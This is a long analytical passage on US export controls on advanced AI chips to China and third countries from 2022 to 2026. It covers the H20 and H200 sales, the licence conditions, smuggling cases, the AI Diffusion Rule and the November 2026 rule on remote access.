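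Supporters of the controls can make a good case from this evidence. China has the world's second-largest economy, excellent engineers and a government determined to lead in AI, yet it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing, measured by electrical power. Its factories are not close to filling the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to about 2 percent by 2027. The controls may also have limited the amount of AI work Chinese companies can do more than the quality of their best models. A company with few chips can still train one very good model by concentrating them on it, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Lin's complaint fits this explanation, and rankings of the best models would barely show this effect.

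Critics can reply that a lead of a few months is too small to justify such sweeping restrictions. The gap between American and Chinese models on major benchmarks was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web, and it narrowed as the controls tightened. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 30 notable Chinese models released in 2025, compared with 50 American ones. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently and buy from domestic suppliers. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare them to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop rival industries from acquiring it.

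DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that the controls failed than it first appears. The company trained V3, the base for R1, on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed, so its results show what a good team could do with a barely restricted chip. The narrowing of the benchmark gap is hard to interpret, because once the leading models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a weaker model can catch up on that test without catching up in general. The comparison to textile machinery is little help in predicting the next few years, because a control that fails over several decades can still provide a valuable delay.

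The bigger problem is that nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. American companies had a large lead before the restrictions had much effect, and American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, so Chinese developers would probably have had fewer chips anyway. Some of them have also learned from the published research and outputs of American models, which would keep the gap between models small even if the shortage of chips were severe. The effect is also hard to date, because Chinese companies built up stocks before each new rule, bought A800s and H800s legally for about a year, and obtained some banned chips through smugglers. A developer's results in 2025 could therefore reflect purchases from 2021, a loophole from 2023 and a shortage that began in 2024. The shortage probably slowed Chinese developers, given their own accounts of it, but the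 data do not support an estimate of the delay in months.

BIS gave weapons as its main reason for the controls, but there is much less evidence about how the controls affected weapons. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 400 nuclear warheads in 2022 and more than 600 by mid-2024. That growth depends more on plutonium, missiles and silos than on AI chips, so it doesn't show that the controls failed. Public data on model rankings and data centres can't show whether the controls delayed a Chinese warhead or missile.

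## The sale of H20 and H200 chips to China, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December it approved sales of the much faster H200. Supporters and opponents of these sales both wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagreed about whether to withhold American chips from Chinese companies or keep those companies dependent on them.

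### Denial and dependence

Supporters of denial argue, as the Biden administration did, that Chinese developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. The argument for dependence is that few Chinese developers will leave Nvidia while they can still buy its chips. Most AI developers write programs for those chips using Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, and moving to a rival such as Huawei means rewriting and retesting much of that work. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and the users who would have found the faults in its software. Nvidia can spend the money from those sales on its next chip, and Washington keeps the power to cut off the supply.

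Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. But security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep".

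Denying China chips works best if it gets none, while making China dependent on American chips works only if it gets enough to make substitutes unattractive. The power to cut off supply is also hard to use, since every cut gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch to substitutes. A government that tries to combine the two strategies will probably sell slightly outdated chips in limited numbers, which is roughly what Washington did. Such a small supply could help China's best laboratories without making anyone dependent.

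### The H20, from ban to revenue share

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 rule's thresholds. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, and for a chip with its density the rule's lower tier began at 2,400. In April 2025 BIS required a licence anyway, using an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a public rule. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its bandwidth to memory or to other chips, and that officials worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

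That reason had a stronger basis in the law than in the chip's capabilities. The H20 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, roughly a twentieth of the older A100's speed, so it is poorly suited to simulating nuclear explosions. But BIS also defines supercomputers by their 32-bit speed, and about 4,500 H20s would reach that threshold if they fitted into the specified space. A large AI data centre could therefore count as a supercomputer even if nobody used it for weapons research.

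Huang lobbied President Trump to drop the ban, and the government began issuing licences that summer. In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan had produced no concrete results by the end of the month. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had not published a regulation implementing it, and Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter.

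Beijing had meanwhile become an obstacle to sales. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy H20s. Phenomenal World reports that the internet regulator later banned all purchases of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the United States restricted them, but renewed American permission could not restore that market.

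### Why memory matters for running models

The H20 was valuable despite its low TPP because Nvidia had cut its processing speed much more than its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from memory.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
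| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 to 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Ceiling in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 |

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. Memory speed then limits an H20 to about 57 tokens per second for a single user, and an H200 to about 69. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, but in this case its processor spends almost all its time waiting for data.

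Operators can produce more tokens per chip by serving many users at once, because reading the model's weights once can produce a token for each user. Each added user requires more arithmetic but no more reading of the weights. By the same rough calculation, an H20's processor reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous users and an H200's at about 206. At those limits, the H200 produces nearly seven times as many tokens in total as the H20. Real systems fall short of these figures because each conversation also takes up memory.

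Training processes huge amounts of text in parallel, so TPP matters much more than memory bandwidth. The H20 was therefore good for running models but weak for training them, while the H200 is good for both. BIS's 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could legally sell China the H20 even though it had more memory bandwidth than the banned H100.

### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

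On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that he said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

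The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider qualifying applications case by case instead of presuming denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. To qualify, an applicant has to meet these conditions:

| Condition | What the applicant must show | Main purpose |
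|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Keeping China behind the newest chips |
| American supply | No delays for American customers, and no factory capacity diverted from them | Protecting American buyers |
| Volume | Total TPP sent to China and Macau at most half of that sold for use in the United States, for the same product | Limiting China's total computing power |
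| End use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons users, including remote ones | Preventing military use |
| Customer checks | The buyer's screening procedures and physical security, and a list of remote users in China and seven other places | Preventing military use and diversion |
| Cloud services | No transfer of model weights to undisclosed users without permission, and no access for barred users to models trained on the chips | Preventing military use |
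| Testing | An independent American laboratory's confirmation of each shipment's specifications | Enforcing the performance ceiling |

BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far above it. BIS also said the policy covered only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China just under the limits. This is a sensible way to keep a rival a generation behind, but it has little to do with what any weapon requires.

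The volume limit also serves the leadership aim. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could sell 500,000 to China. A limit of that size affects the balance between the two countries' industries, but it would hardly constrain an army that needs a few thousand chips.

The supply condition manages trade by putting American customers first, and BIS said it wanted to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. Applicants may have trouble meeting the condition honestly. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, Kress said supply would limit the company's growth until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Nvidia could truthfully promise that Chinese orders would not displace American ones only if the H200 used factory capacity that its newer chips did not need.

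Most of the protection against military use comes from the end-use and customer conditions. BIS already prohibited unlicensed exports for Chinese military and weapons purposes, so part of the certification repeats existing law. The requirements on remote access and trained models are new, and they address a real problem, because an army can benefit from a chip without possessing it.

The rules leave an odd gap, however. The restriction on transferring model weights applies where the buyer or user provides cloud computing. Read literally, it would stop Alibaba, a large cloud provider, from publishing a model trained on these chips unless BIS agreed. A laboratory that rented no computing to others could train a model on its own H200s and publish the weights, and the Chinese army could then download them. The exporter must still confirm that the chips are not for military use, but a civilian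 laboratory could truthfully give that assurance.

All of this is difficult to check. The exporter relies on information from the Chinese customer. BIS promises to confirm "relevant elements" of the certification, but none of the conditions requires an inspection after delivery, even of the limited kind that officials carried out on exported computers in the 1990s.

Laboratory testing in the United States is easier to carry out. It can show whether a company is shipping a faster chip than it declared, but not who will use the chip in China.

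### Charging for permission

The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States. The January rule itself contains no payment clause, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, have them tested and pay the tariff before shipping them to China.

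Nvidia has to ship the chips through the United States because the new policy covers only exports from there. Shipments of the same chips to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington 2026). Passing through the United States does not make the chips safer. The testing requirement explains part of the route, but BIS could have approved laboratories in Taiwan. The route makes much more sense as a way to collect the tariff.

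Collecting the money through a tariff avoids two legal problems that the 15 percent share of H20 revenue would have raised. ECRA forbids the government to charge fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A lawyer could describe the H20 payments as voluntary, but a payment that a company must agree to in order to get a licence closely resembles a fee. A tariff is easier to defend because it is a tax on imports. However, the administration imposed it under a law meant for imports that threaten national security, which is a poor fit for chips on their way to China.

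Charging exporters fits ECRA's purposes even less well than it fits the act's wording on fees. Raising revenue is not among the act's listed purposes. If a sale would endanger national security, a payment to the Treasury doesn't remove the danger. If the sale is safe, the act's instruction to use controls only as far as necessary suggests that the exporter should not need a licence.

A defender could argue that the charge serves the leadership aim by making chips more expensive for a rival, which then buys fewer. A government unsure how much to restrict might reasonably prefer a tax to a ban. But the policy gives officials a financial reason to approve sales and none to find out how buyers use the chips. It also makes American warnings about Chinese military AI less credible to allies whose companies Washington asks to give up sales without compensation. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls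 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a broader shift towards using export controls as a foreign policy tool. Washington and Beijing also bargained over the chips in trade negotiations.

A court may never decide the question. Nvidia wanted the sales, so it had little reason to sue, and judges usually defer to the government on export licensing.

### What reached China

Deliveries started slowly. By May 2026 the US government had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In mid-July Kessler said that deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin (2026). Nvidia said its H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July, which means less than $890 million.

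Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. But on 17 November Kress, who had just become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia may also have stopped because these sales were less profitable than its others, or because Beijing was blocking large imports.

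The number of chips is harder to establish. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The larger figure of 600,000 chips is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's reported H200 sales to China, which come to less than $3.3 billion over the two quarters. That would be about $5,500 per chip, far below any plausible price. If the chips cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, the reported sales would cover at most about 130,000. Either the estimate is too high, or most of the stockpile belonged to intermediaries or had not yet appeared in Nvidia's reported China sales.

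Even the smaller deliveries matter, because a company with 10,000 H200s can do serious training. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, and 10,000 of them could repeat that training run in about 12 days, though newer models can take far more computing.

### Whether sales slow Chinese self-sufficiency

Imported chips can hold back Huawei only if they take sales from it. There was little sign of that in 2026, because Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could buy. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. When chips are this scarce, an imported chip mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

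Chinese production of AI chips seems to depend more on factory capacity and memory supply than on demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's output will fall further behind Nvidia's by 2027. The research firm TechInsights also found processors made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910C, so some of Huawei's supply came from outside China.

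Chinese chips also still trailed Nvidia's in quality. On paper, Huawei's 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. But Huawei's published plans for the 950PR, due in early 2026, implied a TPP of about 8,000, lower than the 910C's. Huawei planned to give the 950PR memory of its own design, so it may have accepted lower performance to use parts it could make without foreign suppliers. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200, particularly for training with Nvidia's software.

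The dependence argument is stronger over a longer period. Developers who keep working in CUDA have less reason to improve the software for Huawei's chips, and poor software could hold Huawei back even after its factories catch up. Chinese demand gives the argument some support. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If delivered, they would be worth over ten times as much as the H200s that Nvidia had reported selling to China.

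China's government also acts as though it believes the argument. According to a July report by The Information, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese processors for running models. This gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market for running models, which their chips can already do, and lets the best laboratories use American chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest.

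That policy weakens the American strategy of dependence, because a seller cannot make a country dependent when that country's government decides how much to import. Washington has also given Chinese companies reasons to look for other suppliers by blocking the H20, permitting it again and talking publicly about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before the 2022 controls, and American permission to buy a 2024 chip is unlikely to persuade it to stop. The evidence from these two years suggests that the sales did little to slow Chinese self-sufficiency, but the period is too short to show what another five years of using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would have done.

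### Whether lost revenue weakens American research

In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that the Chinese data-centre market was worth about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. If research depends on revenue, as Leung and colleagues argued in 2019, losing access to that market should eventually have slowed Nvidia's research.

Limits on sales to China have not so far held back Nvidia's research spending. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, the company's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent in a year. Its operating expenses, most of which go on research and development, rose 57 percent to $9.2 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, about three times its operating expenses. Nvidia could therefore increase its research budget substantially without selling any chips to China. The $2.4 billion of H200 sales was a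 small part of its revenue even in their best quarter.

Nvidia also had more demand than it could supply. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 percent the following year, but that limited supply would hold it to about 70 percent. Memory was especially scarce, and each H200 uses 141 gigabytes of a fast type that newer Nvidia chips also need. During such a shortage, refusing a Chinese order may cost Nvidia very little, because it can use the parts in a more profitable chip for another customer.

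These figures come from one company during an unusual boom. If demand elsewhere fell, the loss of Chinese customers would matter much more to Nvidia, and the claim about research should be reconsidered. That claim may already be stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment such as ASML, which has relied far more on Chinese customers. But the revenue argument is weakest for the H200, the product for which Nvidia and the administration used it most.

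## Chips in third countries: the rules of January 2025 and November 2026

Chinese companies could get Nvidia's best chips, or the use of them, through other countries. A developer in Shanghai could rent the chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, or find a dealer in Southeast Asia willing to lie about where a shipment was going. American law banned smuggling the chips but not renting them remotely. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

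The Biden administration planned to limit how many chips most countries could have. The Trump administration abandoned that plan in May 2025, and in November 2026 it issued a rule that depends mainly on who uses the chips.

### Eighteen allies and everyone else

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. The rule's exceptions sorted countries into three groups.

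Companies based in 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Buyers from China and other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. The remaining countries (about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*) could import chips only up to certain limits.

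BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing by that number shows how many chips each limit allowed:

| Buyers in the capped countries | TPP limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer placing small orders without a licence | 26,900,000 a year | about 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in one country together | 790,000,000 to the end of 2027 | about 50,000 |
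| One vetted company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

BIS could double a country's cap if its government promised to protect the chips. Vetted companies had their own allowances, which did not count against the country's cap. To qualify, a company had to pass a review by several government departments, follow security guidelines and disclose any business with governments or armed forces in embargoed countries.

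Data-centre companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a status that let them build almost anywhere. Companies with this status could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates.

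The small-order exception was probably the rule's weakest point. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so 30 small buyers could together have imported more in one year than the cap allowed all licensed buyers over three. BIS excluded sales through distributors from the exception, which made it harder to hide a buyer behind a chain of dealers. But a smuggler could still have set up several companies and signed a certificate for each. Anthropic, which supported the Diffusion Rule, asked BIS to make this exception smaller.

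### Keeping partners a year behind

BIS cited both nonproliferation and technology leadership as reasons. It repeated its warning from the previous month that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also wrote that national security required the United States to "maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry". One reason for treating American developers generously was that they might need large data centres abroad to keep that lead.

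The limits fit the leadership aim better. BIS set the allowances for vetted companies at roughly the size of the computing cluster that developers had needed 12 months earlier for the most advanced models. Governments set thresholds this way for competitors, but these companies had already passed a security review.

BIS also defended the delay on safety grounds. If the largest clusters and newest models spread in stages, developers would have time to discover each generation's dangers and build safeguards before it reached more countries. This is a reasonable use of delay in nonproliferation, provided the safeguards arrive in time. But a buyer in a capped country could get 1,700 H100s a year with little scrutiny, far more than a small weapons project would need. A separate part of the rule controlled the weights of advanced models, but foreign users could still send questions to those models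 over the internet.

### Protests and withdrawal

The division into three groups angered governments that considered themselves close American partners. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies, and the European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was in the same group as countries with no American alliance, as were Israel, Switzerland and Singapore.

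Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft argued that its caps would drive countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's concern was plausible in the long term, but in 2025 Chinese developers needed Huawei's limited output themselves, so the caps were more likely to leave countries short of chips than to make them switch to Huawei. The caps might also have persuaded governments to plan to do without American suppliers.

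Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal and the replacement came 18 months later.

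Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have reduced diversion. Their withdrawal let Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil keep placing large orders without the licences they would have needed from May 2025. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, but BIS did not impose any until November 2026.

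### Selling the whole package

The Trump administration wanted other countries to build their AI industries on American technology. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies sells chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications together. The government can give the packages it selects diplomatic support and help with financing, but the sellers must still follow export controls.

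The administration's argument for making customers dependent on American technology is stronger for third countries than it was for China. Most of their governments, unlike China's, are not spending heavily to replace Nvidia's chips, and few have an industry that could.

The largest deals were in the Gulf, where chip exports had required licences since 2023. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. The Emirates promised to finance data centres at least as large in the United States.

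These quantities went well beyond what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a local company. If G42's share were 100,000 B200 chips a year, each with a TPP of about 36,000, it would add 3.6 billion TPP a year. Within two years the total would exceed the 5.06 billion TPP that BIS had planned to allow even a vetted company by 2027.

Deliveries began on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. It required both to meet security and reporting conditions, so Washington was still vetting large buyers much as it had planned to under the Diffusion Rule.

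Negotiating country by country let the administration ask for more than security, including investment in the United States. It also avoided telling 120 governments at once where they ranked. However, the Diffusion Rule had published its criteria, so a government that wanted more chips could see what it had to offer. Under the new approach, countries could not easily tell whether Washington would judge them on safeguards, investment or friendship with the president. Large Gulf data centres also put many advanced chips where American officials have limited power to inspect them, so security conditions mattered more there than they would have in the United States.

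### Smugglers and subsidiaries

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain because successful shipments go undetected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is slightly more than the largest number of H200s that Nvidia's reported sales to China in 2026 could plausibly have covered. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

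Criminal cases confirm the smuggling methods but are little help in estimating the total. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had obtained servers worth about $390 million by misstating who would use them. In November American prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that they said had sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in that scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand.

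Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is more than three times the H200 sales to China that Nvidia reported for the two quarters to October 2026. However, the deals may have covered a longer period, and many of the chips may not have been diverted.

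ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's account of the case. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents checked the company's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

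Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Malaysia opened its own inquiry in November 2026 and said it would not let others use the country to get around export controls. The suspicions remain unproven.

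Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Lutnick did hold back for that reason, the government delayed enforcing a security control to protect trade diplomacy, and no threshold or licence condition can prevent that kind of delay.

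Some buyers were Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China and did not need to smuggle. BIS had required licences for sales to such companies since November 2023, wherever they were located. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* reports that BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it did.

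BIS allowed data centres that had received chips without a licence to go on using and servicing them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. That was probably fair to operators who had misunderstood an unclear policy, but it also let companies that had exploited the confusion keep their computing power.

The guidance also contrasts oddly with the easing of H200 sales to China. The January 2026 rule that eased those sales kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to the Federal Register (2026). American officials would have a better chance of inspecting chips in Malaysia than in Beijing, so a policy concerned mainly with military use might have been stricter on sales to Chinese companies inside China than outside it.

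### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

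The main control is on the end use of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The control applies everywhere outside the United States and also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Norway bought chips for local customers and later wanted to rent them to Alibaba, it could need an American licence even though the chips would not move.

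The second control requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt only if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also restores the licence requirements that applied to dozens of other countries before the Diffusion Rule, and tightens the checks that chip factories must make on some foreign designers.

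Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", in the words of the rule.

This unusual penalty seems to reflect the limits of BIS's authority. Since BIS had treated remote computing as outside its rules, it chose to regulate the supply of chips to the data centre instead of the rental. The penalty therefore matters less to an operator that needs no more chips than to one planning to expand. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as significant but contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a reasonable complaint if the government now treated those rentals as violations.

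BIS exempted recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The exemption helps Chinese companies with large foreign businesses, and the data centres that serve them, while still restricting the training of frontier models. It may be hard to police because the same chips can run recommendation systems and train language models, so someone has to check what a data centre's customer is running as well as who the customer is.

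### What the threshold allows

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. An operator using the newer B200 would reach it with about 333 chips. Because the threshold is fixed, operators will reach it with fewer chips as chips improve.

This is a small amount of computing power for a leading AI company. Running continuously, 760 H100s would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's 2024 model V3. A company trying to catch up with the best models of late 2026 would want many times more computing power. But 95 servers are plenty for adapting an existing model or serving a modest number of customers. The threshold is therefore well suited to BIS's stated purpose of preventing Chinese companies from carrying out large training runs.

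The rule is much less useful against weapons. Johnson connects it to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, but a team that wanted a model's help with a pathogen could use just a few servers. If the team were based in a country not under an arms embargo, the chips it rented would not count towards the threshold, however many there were. Other American controls still cover weapons programmes and military users, but BIS relies on someone discovering the purpose.

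To stop operators from dividing a large service among several buildings, BIS adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as a single system. This avoids the weakness that clusters exposed in the computer controls of the 1990s. However, a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Training one model on all 7,000 would require connecting the sites, which would slow the work and might make them count as linked. The company could run copies of a finished model without connecting the sites, because each site could serve its own users.

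The rule also seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company might therefore still be able to rent these chips from an American data centre. American authorities can investigate such a rental more easily than one abroad, but this gap would be strange if the aim were to keep Chinese developers from using the computing power at all.

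### Two bills in Congress

Congress has been considering a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, would extend American export-control law to people who use controlled technology over a network. BIS could then require a licence for a rental without having to show that someone had exported or transferred a chip. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not approved it when BIS issued the November rule.

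The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location, and it would require sellers to report signs of diversion. It was one of several chip bills still before the Senate in November 2026.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a message over any distance. The chip also needs a secret key that a smuggler cannot copy to another device.

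Such a check could catch the diversion that officials suspect at Megaspeed, but it would not detect Chinese customers renting chips that stayed in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would address those rentals but not the diversion. Congress would need both measures to cover the two routes, and officials would still have to find out who was behind each rental.

Tracking can also hurt chip sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 might contain tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied this and argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers. Confirming a chip's location does not require a way to shut it down, but foreign buyers may not trust American assurances that no shutdown function exists.

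### Countries or customers

The Diffusion Rule could limit the damage from a customer that lied. If Malaysia could import only 50,000 H100s under licences, licensed dealers there could not divert 140,000, no matter how well they forged their paperwork. But honest Malaysian companies faced the same cap, and so did companies in Poland and Switzerland, where there was much less evidence of smuggling. The rule therefore protected a technological lead in a way that put at risk the sales and alliances on which that lead partly depends.

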